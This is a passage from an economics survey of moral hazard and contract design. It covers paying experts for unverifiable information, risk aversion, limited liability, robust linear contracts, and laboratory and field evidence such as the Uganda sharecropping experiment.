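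U₀/κ ≥ (1 − q)a₀ + q a₁.

In the running example, a₀ and a₁ are both 0.3125. Both rise as the target beliefs move away from the prior, so the threshold is higher when the agent has to learn more. If a target is cheap, so is any less informative one. If the agent has any positive outside option, the principal can cheaply induce some small amount of learning. The threshold also falls when information costs less. If κ were 0.5, the bonus for a correct report would be 0.25 and the threshold for U₀ would fall to about 0.156.

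With more than two states, an agent whose outside option is zero is paid nothing in each state for the report that earns the least in that state. The fixed differences then determine all the other payments. Sharma, Tsakas and Voorneveld (2025) derive a formula for the lowest expected payment in *Procuring Unverifiable Information*. An earlier draft covered only two states, where this payment always rises with the amount of learning. With more states, the principal may be able to pay less for a more informative investigation, even though it costs the expert more to carry out.

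The principal has to pay more because the agent is flexible. If the consultant could only carry out the target investigation or do nothing, a bonus of 0.25 would be enough, because he would expect 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125 from investigating and the same from guessing. Expected pay would be half as high. A flexible consultant offered 0.25 would investigate less, stopping at beliefs of 3/8 and 5/8.

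### When the agent can quit after investigating

So far, the agent has been able to refuse the contract only at the start. But a consultant may also investigate, dislike what he finds, and take another job without reporting. If he quits with belief x, he gets U₀ − κc(x), because he still bears the learning cost. To stop him from planning to quit, the supporting line must lie on or above this curve at every belief, not just at the prior.

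Whitmeyer and Zhang give an example of what can go wrong. The prior is 0.6, the cost is 2(x − 0.6)², the outside option is worth 0.65, and the target beliefs are again 1/4 and 3/4. The first contract in the table never pays less than zero and gives the agent exactly 0.65 if he follows the plan.

| Contract | Report of 1/4: pay if the product fails / succeeds | Report of 3/4: pay if the product fails / succeeds | Rent |
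|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cannot quit later | 1.0125 / 0 | 0.0125 / 1 | 0 |
| Agent can quit, deep pockets | 1.245 / −0.155 | 0.245 / 0.845 | 0 |
| Agent can quit, floor at zero | 1.051 / 0 | 0.051 / 1 | 0.015 |

If the agent can quit, he will not follow the plan under the first contract. He can investigate less and end up with a belief of about 0.52 or 0.77. At 0.77 he reports 3/4, and at 0.52 he quits and takes his outside option. This gives him about 0.662 on average.

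The principal can prevent this by moving pay from success to failure. The agent is tempted to quit when he becomes more pessimistic about the product, so she raises both payments for failure by 0.2325 and cuts both payments for success by 0.155. His average pay stays the same because success is one and a half times as likely as failure. His incentives to learn also stay the same because, in each state, the payments for both reports change by the same amount. The new line touches the quitting curve only at the prior, so he never gains by planning to leave. The same adjustment works for any target, so a risk-neutral agent's option to quit doesn't raise the principal's costs if the agent has enough money to cover any losses under the contract.

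If payments can't go below zero, the principal cannot charge the agent 0.155 for a wrong report, so the cheapest contract she can use is the third one, which leaves him a small rent. In general, if the agent can't quit, a target is cheap only if U₀/κ is at least the weighted average of a₀ and a₁. If he can quit, U₀/κ must be at least the larger of the two. In this example, the outside option would have to be worth at least 0.645 if he can't quit and 0.805 if he can. In the running example the two thresholds are equal, so it makes no difference whether he can quit.

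This freedom to move pay between states is special to information. When the agent produces physical output and can leave after privately observing it, every payment must give him at least his outside option. This is in effect a payment floor, so he usually gets a rent. Selling him the project fails in both settings. For information, it fails because the sale fixes how his payoff varies between states, and the resulting line touches the quitting curve at the prior only by coincidence.

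Sometimes the principal is better off letting the agent quit. In another example from Whitmeyer and Zhang, she gains 1 if her decision matches the state, the prior is about 0.45, and the agent's outside option is worth 0.05. If he always reports, she does best when his belief ends up at 0.27 or 0.73, which earns her about 0.57. She can instead offer a contract with only one possible report, 0.73. He then learns less, and leaves if his belief falls to about 0.39. She learns as much from his departure as she would from a report, and doesn't have to pay him for it. She earns about 0.58, and his payoff rises to about 0.06. But this works only if losing him does her little harm. If she would have to find a new adviser, she may prefer to pay him to stay.

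### Risk-averse experts

A risk-averse expert is as costly to motivate as a risk-averse worker, and for the same reason. Among targets whose beliefs all lie strictly between 0 and 1, only learning nothing is cheap to implement, even if the expert can pay large penalties. The principal can't pay a flat sum and punish only outcomes that reveal a deviation, because each target belief leaves some doubt, and an honest expert who has done all his work will sometimes be wrong.

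Suppose the consultant in the running example has square-root utility and an outside option worth 1. The first-best cost is 1.0625², or about 1.129. When his learning is hidden, a correct report must give him 0.5 more utility than a wrong one. The cheapest payments are then about 1.41 for a correct report and 0.47 for a wrong one, with an expected cost of 1.176. This exceeds the first-best cost by a risk premium of 0.047, which is 36 per cent of the 0.129 that learning would cost in the first best.

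That share stays large even if the consultant is asked to learn less. For target beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 it is about 48 per cent, and it approaches 50 per cent as the beliefs get closer to the prior. In the earlier example of a project that could succeed or fail, modest targets were nearly cheap because success, and hence the higher payment, was rare. Here, a consultant who has learned very little is right about half the time, so the outcome of his bet is almost as uncertain as it can be.

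At the other extreme, a consultant who learns the truth for certain bears no risk, just as the agent bore none when the project was certain to succeed. With quadratic costs, the principal can cheaply get the consultant to learn the truth for certain, as long as the principal can punish a mistake enough.

Without a floor on pay, a risk-averse agent gets no rent if he can leave only at the start, but he usually gets one if he can quit after investigating. The principal can always find payments that prevent quitting and leave him no rent, but these may vary too much between states. She may find it cheaper to give him a small rent and vary his pay less.

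### What the principal can verify

An unverifiable report costs much more than hard evidence. The table shows the cheapest contracts for the running example when the agent is risk neutral, payments cannot be negative and his outside option is worth zero.

| What pay can depend on | Payment | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| The findings themselves | 0.0625 for evidence that supports a belief of 1/4 or 3/4 | 0.0625 |
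| The report and the true state | 0.5 for a correct report | 0.375 |
| The report and a signal that is right 90% of the time | 0.625 if they agree | 0.4375 |
| The report and a signal that is right 70% of the time | 1.25 if they agree | 0.75 |
| The report and a signal that is right 55% of the time | 5 if they agree | 2.625 |

Rappoport and Somma (2017) studied the case in the first row, where the principal can verify what the agent found but not how he looked for it. According to *Buying Opinions*, they found that the principal can reach the first best if the agent is risk neutral, even with a payment floor, or if he is risk averse and there is no floor.

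The risk-neutral result is the earlier case of linear costs, where the observable outcome is now the belief, so the principal reimburses the agent for the cost of each belief. If the agent is risk-averse, she can pay him the same amount for every target belief and less for any other, which would show that he had deviated.

In *Designing Incentives for Heterogeneous Researchers*, Yoder (2022) gives drug trials as an example of hard evidence, since US law requires companies to register them and report the results. Academic research may not qualify, because researchers can choose which findings to publish. Even with hard evidence, the principal may not know what the agent would have done if he had found something else. A lawyer who quickly finds proof of gross negligence may stop there, and her client will never know how hard she would have looked otherwise. But Yoder shows that in his model,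 with two states and risk-neutral researchers, the principal loses nothing by paying for results instead of for the investigation itself, even when she does not know how costly research is for the researcher.

#### When the state is only partly observable

A product's long-run profitability may take years to emerge, but the consultant wants to be paid sooner. Xia considers a principal who can base pay only on the report and on a noisy signal of the state, such as early sales. The agent can learn about the state but not directly about the signal.

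With two states, the principal can use any informative signal to implement every target the agent can reach. Suppose the signal is right 70 per cent of the time and she pays t if it agrees with the report. When the product succeeds, a report of 3/4 earns 0.7t on average and a report of 1/4 earns 0.3t. The difference has to be 0.5, so t = 1.25. A consultant who ends up with the wrong belief still collects 0.3t on average, which adds to his rent. The required payment grows without limit as the signal becomes less informative. If a risk-neutral consultant could bear losses, the principal could subtract the whole rent from every payment, and the target would still be cheap to implement.

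Xia also compares signals. Suppose an alternative signal gives a bad reading half the time if the product fails and one time in five if it succeeds. Its bad reading is slightly stronger evidence of failure than that of the 70 per cent signal, but its good reading is weaker evidence of success. Expected pay would rise from 0.75 to about 0.88. Xia proves that the 70 per cent signal is cheaper for any target and any cost of learning, although neither signal is more informative for every purpose. Both readings matter because an expert has to be rewarded for being right in either state, whereas only the single most informative outcome mattered for a risk-neutral agent with two physical actions and a payment floor.

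With three or more states, being informative is not enough. In an example adapted from Xia, with rounded numbers, demand can be low, medium or high, and early sales can be poor, fair or good.

| Demand | Poor sales | Fair sales | Good sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| High | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The probabilities in the medium-demand row are the averages of those in the other two rows. For any report, an expert who is sure that demand is medium expects the same pay as one who thinks low and high demand are equally likely, so the principal cannot pay him to tell these two cases apart. If no state's row is a combination of the others, she can give him any expected payment she likes in each state, and so implement any target he can reach. The general condition resembles Hermalin and Katz's, but it concerns mixtures of states instead of mixtures of actions.

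#### Pay that depends on a decision

Many contracts for scouts and recruiters depend on what the principal does, not on the state. Baseball scouts get a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team, and headhunters get a share of the salary if the firm hires their candidate. If the principal followed every report, pay would depend on the report alone, and the agent would send whichever report paid more. Whitmeyer and Zhang note that the principal therefore needs some information of her own that she can use to overrule the agent, such as the results of a trial at the team's training ground.

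The principal's own information must be neither too weak nor too strong. If it is very weak and the target requires the agent's findings to be decisive, she will always follow his report, so she cannot implement that target. If it is very strong, she will ignore his report and has no reason to hire him. In between, she may follow her own information after one report and disregard it after the other, but she then has one free number left instead of two. If the agent can quit after investigating, he usually gets a rent even if he is risk neutral and wealthy enough to bear large losses.

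A principal who sees the true state but can't prove it in court may be able to use a mediator. Whitmeyer and Zhang describe work in progress on a scheme in which the mediator occasionally has the agent learn almost everything and penalises the principal if she appears to have lied. If she can afford large penalties, this scheme can come close to a contract based on the state. If her only source of information is a single agent, no scheme will work, because she can never reward him for being right.

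The principal can also leave the decision to the expert. *Contracts for acquiring information* (Clark and Reggiani, 2021) shows that any contract that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other has three parts: a share of output, a transfer that depends on the state, and a distortion. In the running example, if a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0, a half share of output gives the consultant the required bonus of 0.5. The transfer changes how much he earns in each state without affecting the information he acquires.

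Delegating the decision can also change which decision is made. Clark and Reggiani describe earlier work by Zermeño in which the agent's choices are distorted towards decisions that reveal the state. Such decisions may be worse for the project, but they make it easier to reward the agent for good information.

### Many experts

A principal who needs a lot of information could divide the work among many agents. Bloedel and Segal (2023), in *The Costly Wisdom of Inattentive Crowds*, study how well this can work when each agent can learn flexibly about the same state and pay can depend on reports and on the state. If the agents are risk neutral, a prediction market reaches the first best. Traders in such a market buy and sell claims that pay out if a given event occurs, so they can profit from what they learn.

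If the agents are risk averse, no mechanism can come close to the first best, even with a large crowd in which each member learns only a little and bears only a small risk. The earlier calculation for square-root utility suggests why. As the consultant's task shrinks, his risk premium shrinks only in proportion to the cost of his learning, so giving a thousand people tiny tasks would still leave the total premium at about half of the total learning cost.

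According to Bloedel and Segal, under broad conditions, the loss arises only when the principal can observe neither how the agents learn nor what they find. This fits Rappoport and Somma's result that, with a single agent, verifiable findings are enough to restore the first best despite risk aversion.

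## How the extra cost changes the target and the total surplus

Most of the examples so far held the target distribution fixed, even when the principal would not have chosen it at that implementation cost. When she chooses the target, a higher cost can change her choice as well as her profit.

Rent is a transfer from the principal to the agent, so it reduces total surplus only if the principal picks a worse target to avoid paying it. A risk premium reduces total surplus even if the target stays the same, because it only compensates the agent for bearing risk and leaves him no better off.

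### A lower target to save on rent

In the running example, success is worth 6 and a success probability of p costs the risk-neutral agent 5p². If he has no wealth and his outside option is worth nothing, the principal must pay him 10p after success, or 10p² on average. Her profit is

6p − 10p²,

which is largest at p = 0.3, half the efficient target.

| Target p | Expected value | Expected pay | Principal's profit | Agent's rent | Total surplus |
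|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.35 |

To raise p from 0.30 to 0.31, the principal would have to offer a higher bonus and pay it even for successes she would have had anyway. The agent's effort cost would rise by about 0.03, but her expected payment would rise by about 0.06, which equals what the increase is worth to her. For the same reason, an employer who has to raise everyone's wage to hire one more worker stops hiring too early.

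If the bonus rose from 3 to 6, the agent would gain 1.35 and the principal would lose only 0.9. But the agent has no money to compensate the principal, and if he promised her part of his bonus, he would have less reason to work.

Suppose instead that he can lose up to ℓ. The principal then pays the larger of 5p² and 10p² − ℓ.

| Agent's wealth ℓ | Target she chooses | Principal's profit | Agent's rent | Total surplus |
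|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

The agent's first 0.45 of wealth only moves money from him to the principal. If he has more than that, she can raise the target without leaving him a rent, and surplus grows. The rent she pays is therefore a poor measure of the lost surplus. In the second row the rent is zero, yet the loss is as large as it is for an agent with no wealth.

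A better outside option raises the target too. If the agent has no wealth but could get 0.8 elsewhere, the principal again chooses p = 0.4. She has to pay him more anyway, so she uses the extra money for incentives. Her profit falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

### A weaker incentive to save on risk

We can see how risk aversion changes the target in the setting of Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1987 model, where the best contract pays a fixed sum plus a share of output. Output x is the agent's effort e plus normal noise with mean zero and variance σ². Effort costs him ke²/2 in money, and his utility is −exp(−ry), where y is his pay minus this cost and r measures his risk aversion. There is no payment floor.

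If his pay is s + bx, its certainty equivalent, less his cost of effort, is

s + be − ke²/2 − rb²σ²/2.

The last term is the risk premium. He chooses e = b/k, where another unit of effort would cost him as much as his share of the extra output. The principal lowers s until he is just willing to sign, so with an outside option of zero she keeps the whole surplus:

b/k − b²/(2k) − rb²σ²/2.

This is largest when the agent's share is

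b = 1/(1 + rkσ²).

The surplus is then b/(2k). If the principal could observe the agent's effort, she would ask for e = 1/k, pay him a flat sum and keep 1/(2k). The contract therefore yields a fraction b of the first-best surplus, where b is the agent's share.

With r = k = σ² = 1, the share is 0.5, effort falls from 1 to 0.5 and surplus falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Half of the loss is the risk premium and half comes from lower effort. If the principal kept effort at 1, the premium would be 0.5, which would reduce the surplus to zero.

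| rkσ² | Agent's share | Surplus kept | Lost to the risk premium | Lost to lower effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 20% | 16% | 64% |

When risk is very costly, the principal offers only weak incentives. The agent then bears little risk, and most of the lost surplus comes from work he doesn't do.

A planner who cared about total surplus but couldn't observe effort would choose the same share as the principal does here. With a payment floor and a risk-neutral agent, the planner would achieve a higher total surplus than the principal. In the running example, a bonus of 6 restores the full surplus of 1.8.

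Limited liability and risk aversion can also occur together. If the agent in the running example has square-root utility, a payment floor of zero and no outside option, the principal has to pay 100p³ on average to implement p. She chooses p = 0.14 and earns 0.57. If she could observe his choice, she would choose p = 0.39 and earn 1.76.

### Which outcomes to aim for

With two outcomes, the principal chooses a target by choosing the probability of the higher one. If output can take many values, the principal must also decide which of them the agent should produce. Georgiadis and colleagues derive a condition for this choice when the agent is flexible, pay cannot fall below zero, and the agent's cost function is twice differentiable.

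Suppose the principal moves a little probability to outcome x. She gains x when it occurs and pays w(x). The move also changes the marginal costs of the outcomes that the target produces, so she has to adjust the payments for them. Let κ(x) be the rate at which these adjustments raise expected pay. The net value of the outcome to her is

x − w(x) − κ(x).

At the principal's best target, all outcomes in the support share the highest net value of any possible outcome. Otherwise, she could profit by moving probability to an outcome with a higher net value.

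In the running example at p = 0.3, success is worth 6 and the bonus is 3. The bonus rises with p at a rate of 10, and the principal pays it with probability 0.3, so κ = 10 × 0.3 = 3. The net value of success is therefore 6 − 3 − 3 = 0, the same as for failure. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the implementation cost may not be convex in the target.

The condition is easiest to use when the agent's cost is an increasing, convex function of the average of some c(x). If the agent is also risk neutral, w(x) and κ(x) are both proportional to c(x), so the shape of c determines the kind of target the principal wants.

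The pattern is the same as for Krähmer's entrepreneur. If c is strictly concave, net value is strictly convex in x, so the principal wants a gamble between the lowest and highest outputs. If c is strictly convex, net value has a single peak, so she aims for one sure output. In an earlier example with c(x) = x², the efficient target was a sure output of 4. A principal who must leave the agent a rent aims for about 3.17 instead, and total surplus falls from 3 to about 2.78.

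Risk aversion favours targets that make the output certain. Suppose that c(x) = x^γ, the agent's cost is a power of the average of c(x), and his utility of money is w^ρ, with ρ < 1. His pay is then proportional to x^(γ/ρ), which curves upwards more than c does. Georgiadis and colleagues find that the principal targets only the lowest and highest outputs if γ ≤ ρ, and a single output if γ ≥ 1. If ρ < γ < 1, the best target is discrete, with all its probability on separate outputs.

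For example, suppose the agent's cost is half the square of average output, and he has square-root utility and no outside option. The principal would aim for an average output of 1 if she could observe his choice. When his choice is hidden, she aims for a sure output of 0.63. Because the agent bears no risk, everything the principal pays above the first-best cost is rent for the agent.

### How large the loss can be

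The principal's choice in the running example reduces the total surplus by a quarter. In *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010) prove an upper limit on such losses when the agent is risk-neutral, has finitely many effort levels and cannot be paid less than zero. The surplus from the efficient effort is at most *n* times the surplus from the effort the principal chooses, where *n* is the number of effort levels, and some projects come arbitrarily close to this limit.

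The proof assumes that the likelihood ratio rises with output and that surplus rises with effort, at least up to a single peak. The proof is simplest when the project either succeeds or fails and the agent has two effort levels. Suppose low effort is free and succeeds with probability q. As in the earlier two-action problem, the agent's rent from high effort is q times the bonus. If high effort is efficient, the bonus need not exceed the value of success. The rent is therefore at most q times the value of success, which is the surplus from low effort.

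Let S_L and S_H denote the surplus from low and high effort. The principal can earn at least S_H − S_L from high effort. She earns all of S_L from low effort, because she pays nothing for it. If she prefers low effort, S_L must be at least S_H − S_L, so S_H is at most twice S_L. With more effort levels, each further level can add at most another S_L to the surplus.

A project with three effort levels shows how the loss can approach this limit. Success is worth 100.

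| Effort | Chance of success | Agent's cost | Bonus | Principal's profit | Agent's rent | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 10% | 8.1 | 90 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| High | 100% | 97.2 | 99 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The agent would get all the extra surplus from more effort, so the principal has no reason to ask for it. If she settles for low effort, the ratio is 2.8. If each step raised the chance of success a hundredfold instead of tenfold, a similar project would have a ratio of 2.98.

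Such projects are unusual. Suppose a flexible agent's cost is proportional to pⁿ, where n is above 1 and the efficient p is below 1. The principal's choice then keeps a fraction

(1 + 1/n) × n^(−1/(n−1))

of the surplus. This is 75 per cent for n = 2 and 77 per cent for n = 3, and it never falls below about 73 per cent.

The limit is also lower when even the worst outcome is valuable. Suppose there are E effort levels, the surplus from the best exceeds that from the worst by at most M, and the lowest output exceeds the minimum wage by d. Balmaceda and colleagues show that the worst-case ratio is then

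[ME + (E − 1)d] / [M + (E − 1)d].

With E = 5, M = 10 and d = 5, this limit is about 2.3 instead of 5. But if the minimum wage exceeds the lowest output, there is no limit, because the principal may not hire anyone for a project that is worth doing.

### Agents who choose their own technology

An agent who benefits from rent may try to create it. An entrepreneur, for example, chooses a product and business model before he meets a venture capitalist. *Optimal technology design* (Garrett, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent who can choose any cost function before the principal offers a contract. In the model, the agent is risk neutral, output cannot exceed 1 and payments cannot be negative.

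The agent could choose a technology that produces an output of 1 at no cost, but then the principal would pay him nothing. The best technology for him is a task that he either completes, producing 1, or fails, producing 0. The principal learns less about his effort from a pass or fail than from a finer measure of output with the same average, so she has to pay more to motivate him.

The agent can complete the task with probability 0.37 (exactly 1/e) for free, but higher probabilities are costly. The principal offers a bonus of 0.63, the agent completes the task for certain, and each of them ends up with 0.37. The target is efficient given this technology, but the unnecessary cost that the agent built into the task reduces total surplus by 0.26.

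In the general form of this technology, a success probability of q is free, and the marginal cost at any higher probability p is 1 − q/p. The principal has to pay a bonus equal to the marginal cost, so she earns p × q/p = q whichever p she asks for. If she strictly preferred certain success to some lower probability, the agent could reduce his total cost by lowering the marginal cost at that probability, without changing the bonus for certain success. At p = 1 his rent is q ln(1/q), which is largest at q = 1/e.

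The same technology shows that the worst-case ratio has no upper limit when the agent can choose any p. If the principal accepts the free probability of success, q, surplus is also q, whereas certain success would yield q(1 + ln(1/q)). The ratio, 1 + ln(1/q), grows very slowly as q falls, and exceeds 10 only if q is below about 1 in 8,100.

Garrett and colleagues assume that designing the technology costs the agent nothing and that he can't secretly switch to a lower-cost one after signing. Real entrepreneurs usually have fewer designs to choose from than in the model. Still, when the agent chooses the technology, its costs may be high because he earns more when they are.

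### When the agent's costs are private

So far the principal has known the agent's costs, which seems a lot to ask of someone who cannot see what he does. In some cases she doesn't need to know them. Suppose the cost in the running example is βp², with β at least 1.5 but otherwise unknown. A bonus of b leads the agent to choose p = b/(2β), so the principal earns

(6 − b) b / (2β).

This is largest at b = 3 for every β, so she should offer half the value of success to everyone.

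If costs also differ in shape, the best bonus depends on the agent. It is 3 for an agent with cost 5p² and 2 for one with cost (25/3)p³. *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Gottlieb and Moreira, 2021) shows that the principal does best by offering a single contract rather than a menu for agents to choose from. This holds for any private information about costs or success probabilities, as long as there are two outcomes, the agent is risk neutral, payments cannot be negative and at least one effort level costs the agent nothing.

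If the principal withdraws every contract except the one with the largest bonus, agents who would have chosen a smaller bonus work harder, which increases surplus. Those agents had been choosing the contract that paid them most for their work, so removing it can only reduce what she pays for the same work.

If the two agents above are equally common, the best single bonus is about 2.5. The first agent then lowers p from 0.3 to 0.25, and the second raises it from 0.28 to about 0.32. Private information therefore moves the second agent closer to his efficient target of 0.49.

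With more than two outcomes, a menu can be better. Liu (2025), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection*, studies a flexible agent who has either high or low costs and whose pay cannot fall below zero. The principal can vary both how steeply pay rises with output and which outputs she rewards. In one of Liu's examples, output can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Producing an average output of a costs the high-cost agent a² and the low-cost agent (2/3)a³, and the efficient output is 0.5 for both.

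| What the principal does | Output of the high-cost agent | Output of the low-cost agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knows each agent's costs | 0.250 | 0.408 |
| Offers the best menu | 0.232 | 0.421 |
| Offers the best single contract | 0.197 | 0.444 |

The best menu offers two contracts. The high-cost agent's contract pays about 0.108 for an output of 0.232, and the low-cost agent's pays about 0.149 for an output of 0.421. Each pays nothing for any other output. The high-cost agent gets more per unit of output, but the low-cost agent doesn't take that contract because it pays nothing for higher output. With only two possible outputs, the principal could not separate the agents this way.

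The high-cost agent creates about 0.009 less surplus than when the principal knows the costs, and the low-cost agent creates about 0.008 more. Liu shows that when c is convex, private information either moves the two agents' efforts in opposite directions or leaves them unchanged, and never raises either effort above the efficient level.

In *Who and How?*, Castro-Pires, Kattwinkel and Knoepfle (2025) find similar menus when there is no payment floor and agents have many possible levels of productivity. If riskier output costs the agent more, the principal offers a list of output targets, each with its own bonus. Each agent picks a target and meets it with certainty. Any shortfall would reveal that he did something else, so hidden action costs the principal nothing, and all the agent's rent comes from his private information.

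For example, suppose producing x costs an agent of productivity θ an amount (1 − θ)x²/2, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The formula then gives targets of 1/(1.5 − 2θ).

| Productivity θ | Efficient output | Target | Bonus | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

Much as in Sappington's model, the principal asks only the most productive agent for the efficient output.

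If riskier output costs the agent less, the best contracts have a base payment and a bonus for the highest possible output. More productive agents choose bigger bonuses and lower base pay. Hidden action can then reduce surplus even though the agent is risk neutral and has no payment floor, because the principal cannot set each agent's success probability directly. In one example from Castro-Pires and colleagues, the principal gives every agent the same contract. The least productive agents succeed less often than they would if she could observe their choices, and some of the more productive agents succeed more often.

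### When the principal doesn't know what the agent can do

A principal who designs a menu still has to know which costs are possible and how likely each one is. The principal in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) knows much less. She knows some of the agent's possible actions, but he may have others that she has never thought of. She judges each contract by the lowest expected profit it could give her across all the other actions he might have. Both sides are risk neutral, and payments cannot be negative.

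A contract that pays the agent a fixed share of output guarantees the principal a minimum expected payoff. Suppose the agent gets one third, and a known action would leave him with 400 after his costs. He will take an unknown action only if it leaves him with at least as much, so his expected pay must be at least 400. The principal gets twice what he is paid, so she expects at least 800.

In general, a share α guarantees the principal (1 − α)/α times what the agent could earn from the known actions. In the running example, he could earn 1.8α², so her guarantee is 1.8α(1 − α), which peaks at 0.45 when α = ½. A half share is the bonus of 3 that she would have chosen anyway, and it earns her 0.9 if the agent has only the known actions. In the worst case, he also has a free action that succeeds just over 15 per cent of the time. This action pays him slightly more than he would earn, after costs,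 by working for p = 0.3, and it leaves her with about 0.45.

Carroll proves that no other fixed contract gives a better guarantee than the best linear one. Suppose output can be 0, 3 or 6. The agent can do nothing at no cost, or work at a cost of 1 and produce these outputs with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If these are his only options, a reward of 2.5 for the highest output implements work at its first-best cost and gives the principal an expected profit of 2.6. But the agent only breaks even, so he could switch to an unknown action that gives him a payoff just above zero, and the principal's guaranteed profit is therefore zero.

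| Contract | Agent's payoff from working | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 for the highest output | 0 | 0 |
| 3.87 for the highest output | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 53% of any output | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The second contract is the best one that rewards only the highest output. With this contract, the agent may have an action that takes no effort and produces an output of 6 about 14 per cent of the time and otherwise nothing. He likes this action as much as working, but the principal earns far less from it. Under a linear contract, the agent can't raise his expected pay without also raising the principal's expected earnings.

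To prove the general result, Carroll plots pay against output and finds the combination of expected output and expected pay that is worst for the principal. He then draws a straight line through that point that lies on or above the whole pay curve. A contract that follows this line pays the agent at least as much at every output, so the amount the agent can be sure of earning doesn't fall. It also keeps the relation between pay and profit that produced the principal's original guarantee. If the contract pays a positive amount at zero output, the principal can remove that fixed payment without changing the agent's choices.

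The guarantee is low partly because of the payment floor. If the agent in the running example could pay upfront, the principal could sell him the project for 1.8. He would accept, since unknown actions can only add to his options, and she would get 1.8 whatever he did next. A principal can therefore secure the surplus she knows about without knowing the agent's other options, if he is risk-neutral and wealthy enough to buy the project.

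The principal can also improve her guarantee by choosing the contract at random. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that she should draw the agent's share of output at random and tell him the result before he acts. An unknown action that is bad for her under one share may not tempt him under another. In some cases, randomizing multiplies her guarantee by an arbitrarily large factor. This gain requires that the agent's available actions not depend on the draw. Offering a menu of contracts cannot raise the guarantee any further, even though the agent knows exactly which actions are available to him.

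## What experiments and field data show

Researchers, like the principal, usually cannot observe an agent's effort, but in a laboratory they can set the cost of effort and record how much each agent chooses.

### Negotiated contracts in the laboratory

Hoppe and Schmitz (2018), in *Hidden Action and Outcome Contractibility*, had 754 students at the University of Cologne play a single round in pairs, as principal and agent. A project earned the principal 26 if it succeeded and 14 otherwise. High effort cost the agent 4 and gave the project a five-in-six chance of success, while low effort cost nothing and always led to failure. The two took turns proposing contracts, and each got 5 if they failed to agree.

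The eight treatments varied whether the contract could specify effort, whether pay could depend on the outcome, and whether the players could exchange messages. The table gives the share of pairs that ended up with high effort.

| Pay can depend on outcome | Messages | Effort in the contract | Effort hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 81% | 61% |
| Yes | Yes | 87% | 81% |
| No | No | 70% | 6% |
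| No | Yes | 65% | 40% |

If the players were risk neutral and cared only about money, hiding effort would make no difference in the first two rows and would eliminate high effort in the last two. The results roughly fit this pattern.

Most agents also responded to incentives as predicted. High effort was worthwhile for the agent only if success paid at least 4.8 more than failure. With hidden effort and no messages, 32 of the 43 contracts met this condition. Under those contracts, 27 of the 32 agents chose high effort, compared with one of the 11 agents under the other contracts.

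Hiding effort still did some harm in the first row. Hoppe and Schmitz think that principals doubted whether agents would realize that effort was in their own interest. Agents could reassure them by sending messages, and the remaining difference in the second row is not statistically significant. Risk aversion would not explain this, because messages do not change how much people dislike risk.

The 40 per cent in the last row is harder to reconcile with the theory, since flat pay gives an agent no reason to work. Messages led pairs to agree on higher wages, and agents often promised to work in return. Agents made such promises in about two-thirds of the cases with high effort and almost never in the others.

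The experimenters set the costs, so the first-best cost of high effort is known to be 4 + 5 = 9. When pay could depend on the outcome and there were no messages, pairs with high effort agreed on an average expected payment of about 13.2 if effort was hidden and 13.4 if the contract specified it. Hiding effort therefore did not raise the price of high effort, and the excess over 9 came from the agents' bargaining power.

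No contract in the experiment could cause either player a loss, so the agent's pay could not fall below 4. The experiment could not have revealed a rent from this floor, because a contract that paid 10 after success and 4 after failure would have implemented high effort at exactly the first-best cost. If low effort had succeeded a third of the time, the cheapest contract that implemented high effort would have paid 12 and 4, leaving the agent a rent of about 1.7.

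Some principals may set pay as if it had a floor even when the rules do not impose one. *Theories of behavior in principal-agent relationships with hidden action* (Keser and Willinger, 2007) compares the standard theory with a "fair-offer" theory, in which the principal protects the agent from any loss and gives him at most half of the surplus. According to Hoppe and Schmitz, pay in Keser and Willinger's experiments typically covered the agent's effort cost, and principals kept at least half of the surplus.

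### Sharecroppers in Uganda

*Moral Hazard* (Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment with 304 tenant farmers in 237 Ugandan villages. BRAC, a development organisation, let plots of about half an acre to young women in return for half the harvest. After the tenants had signed, BRAC improved the terms for some of them at random. One group could keep 75 per cent of the harvest. Another still kept 50 per cent but would also receive a payment at harvest time worth about a quarter of a typical harvest. For half of this second group the payment was fixed, and for the other half a lottery determined part of it.

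A larger share of the harvest strengthens a tenant's incentives, but it also raises her income and exposes her to more risk. Extra payments, some fixed and some risky, raised tenants' income without changing their incentives. All the tenants had signed the same contract, so the results cannot reflect different kinds of people choosing different terms.

| Terms | Value of output, compared with $95 in the control group |
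|---|---|
| 75% share | +$56 |
| 50% share and a fixed payment | +$18 |
| 50% share and a risky payment | −$7 |

Dollar amounts are adjusted for local prices. Only the first difference is statistically significant. Burchardi and colleagues conclude that incentives, rather than income or risk, explain the 60 per cent rise in output. The two payment groups together produced only $5 more than the control group, significantly less than the gain from a larger share. But the first two rows do not differ significantly from each other, so a safe rise in income may account for part of the effect.

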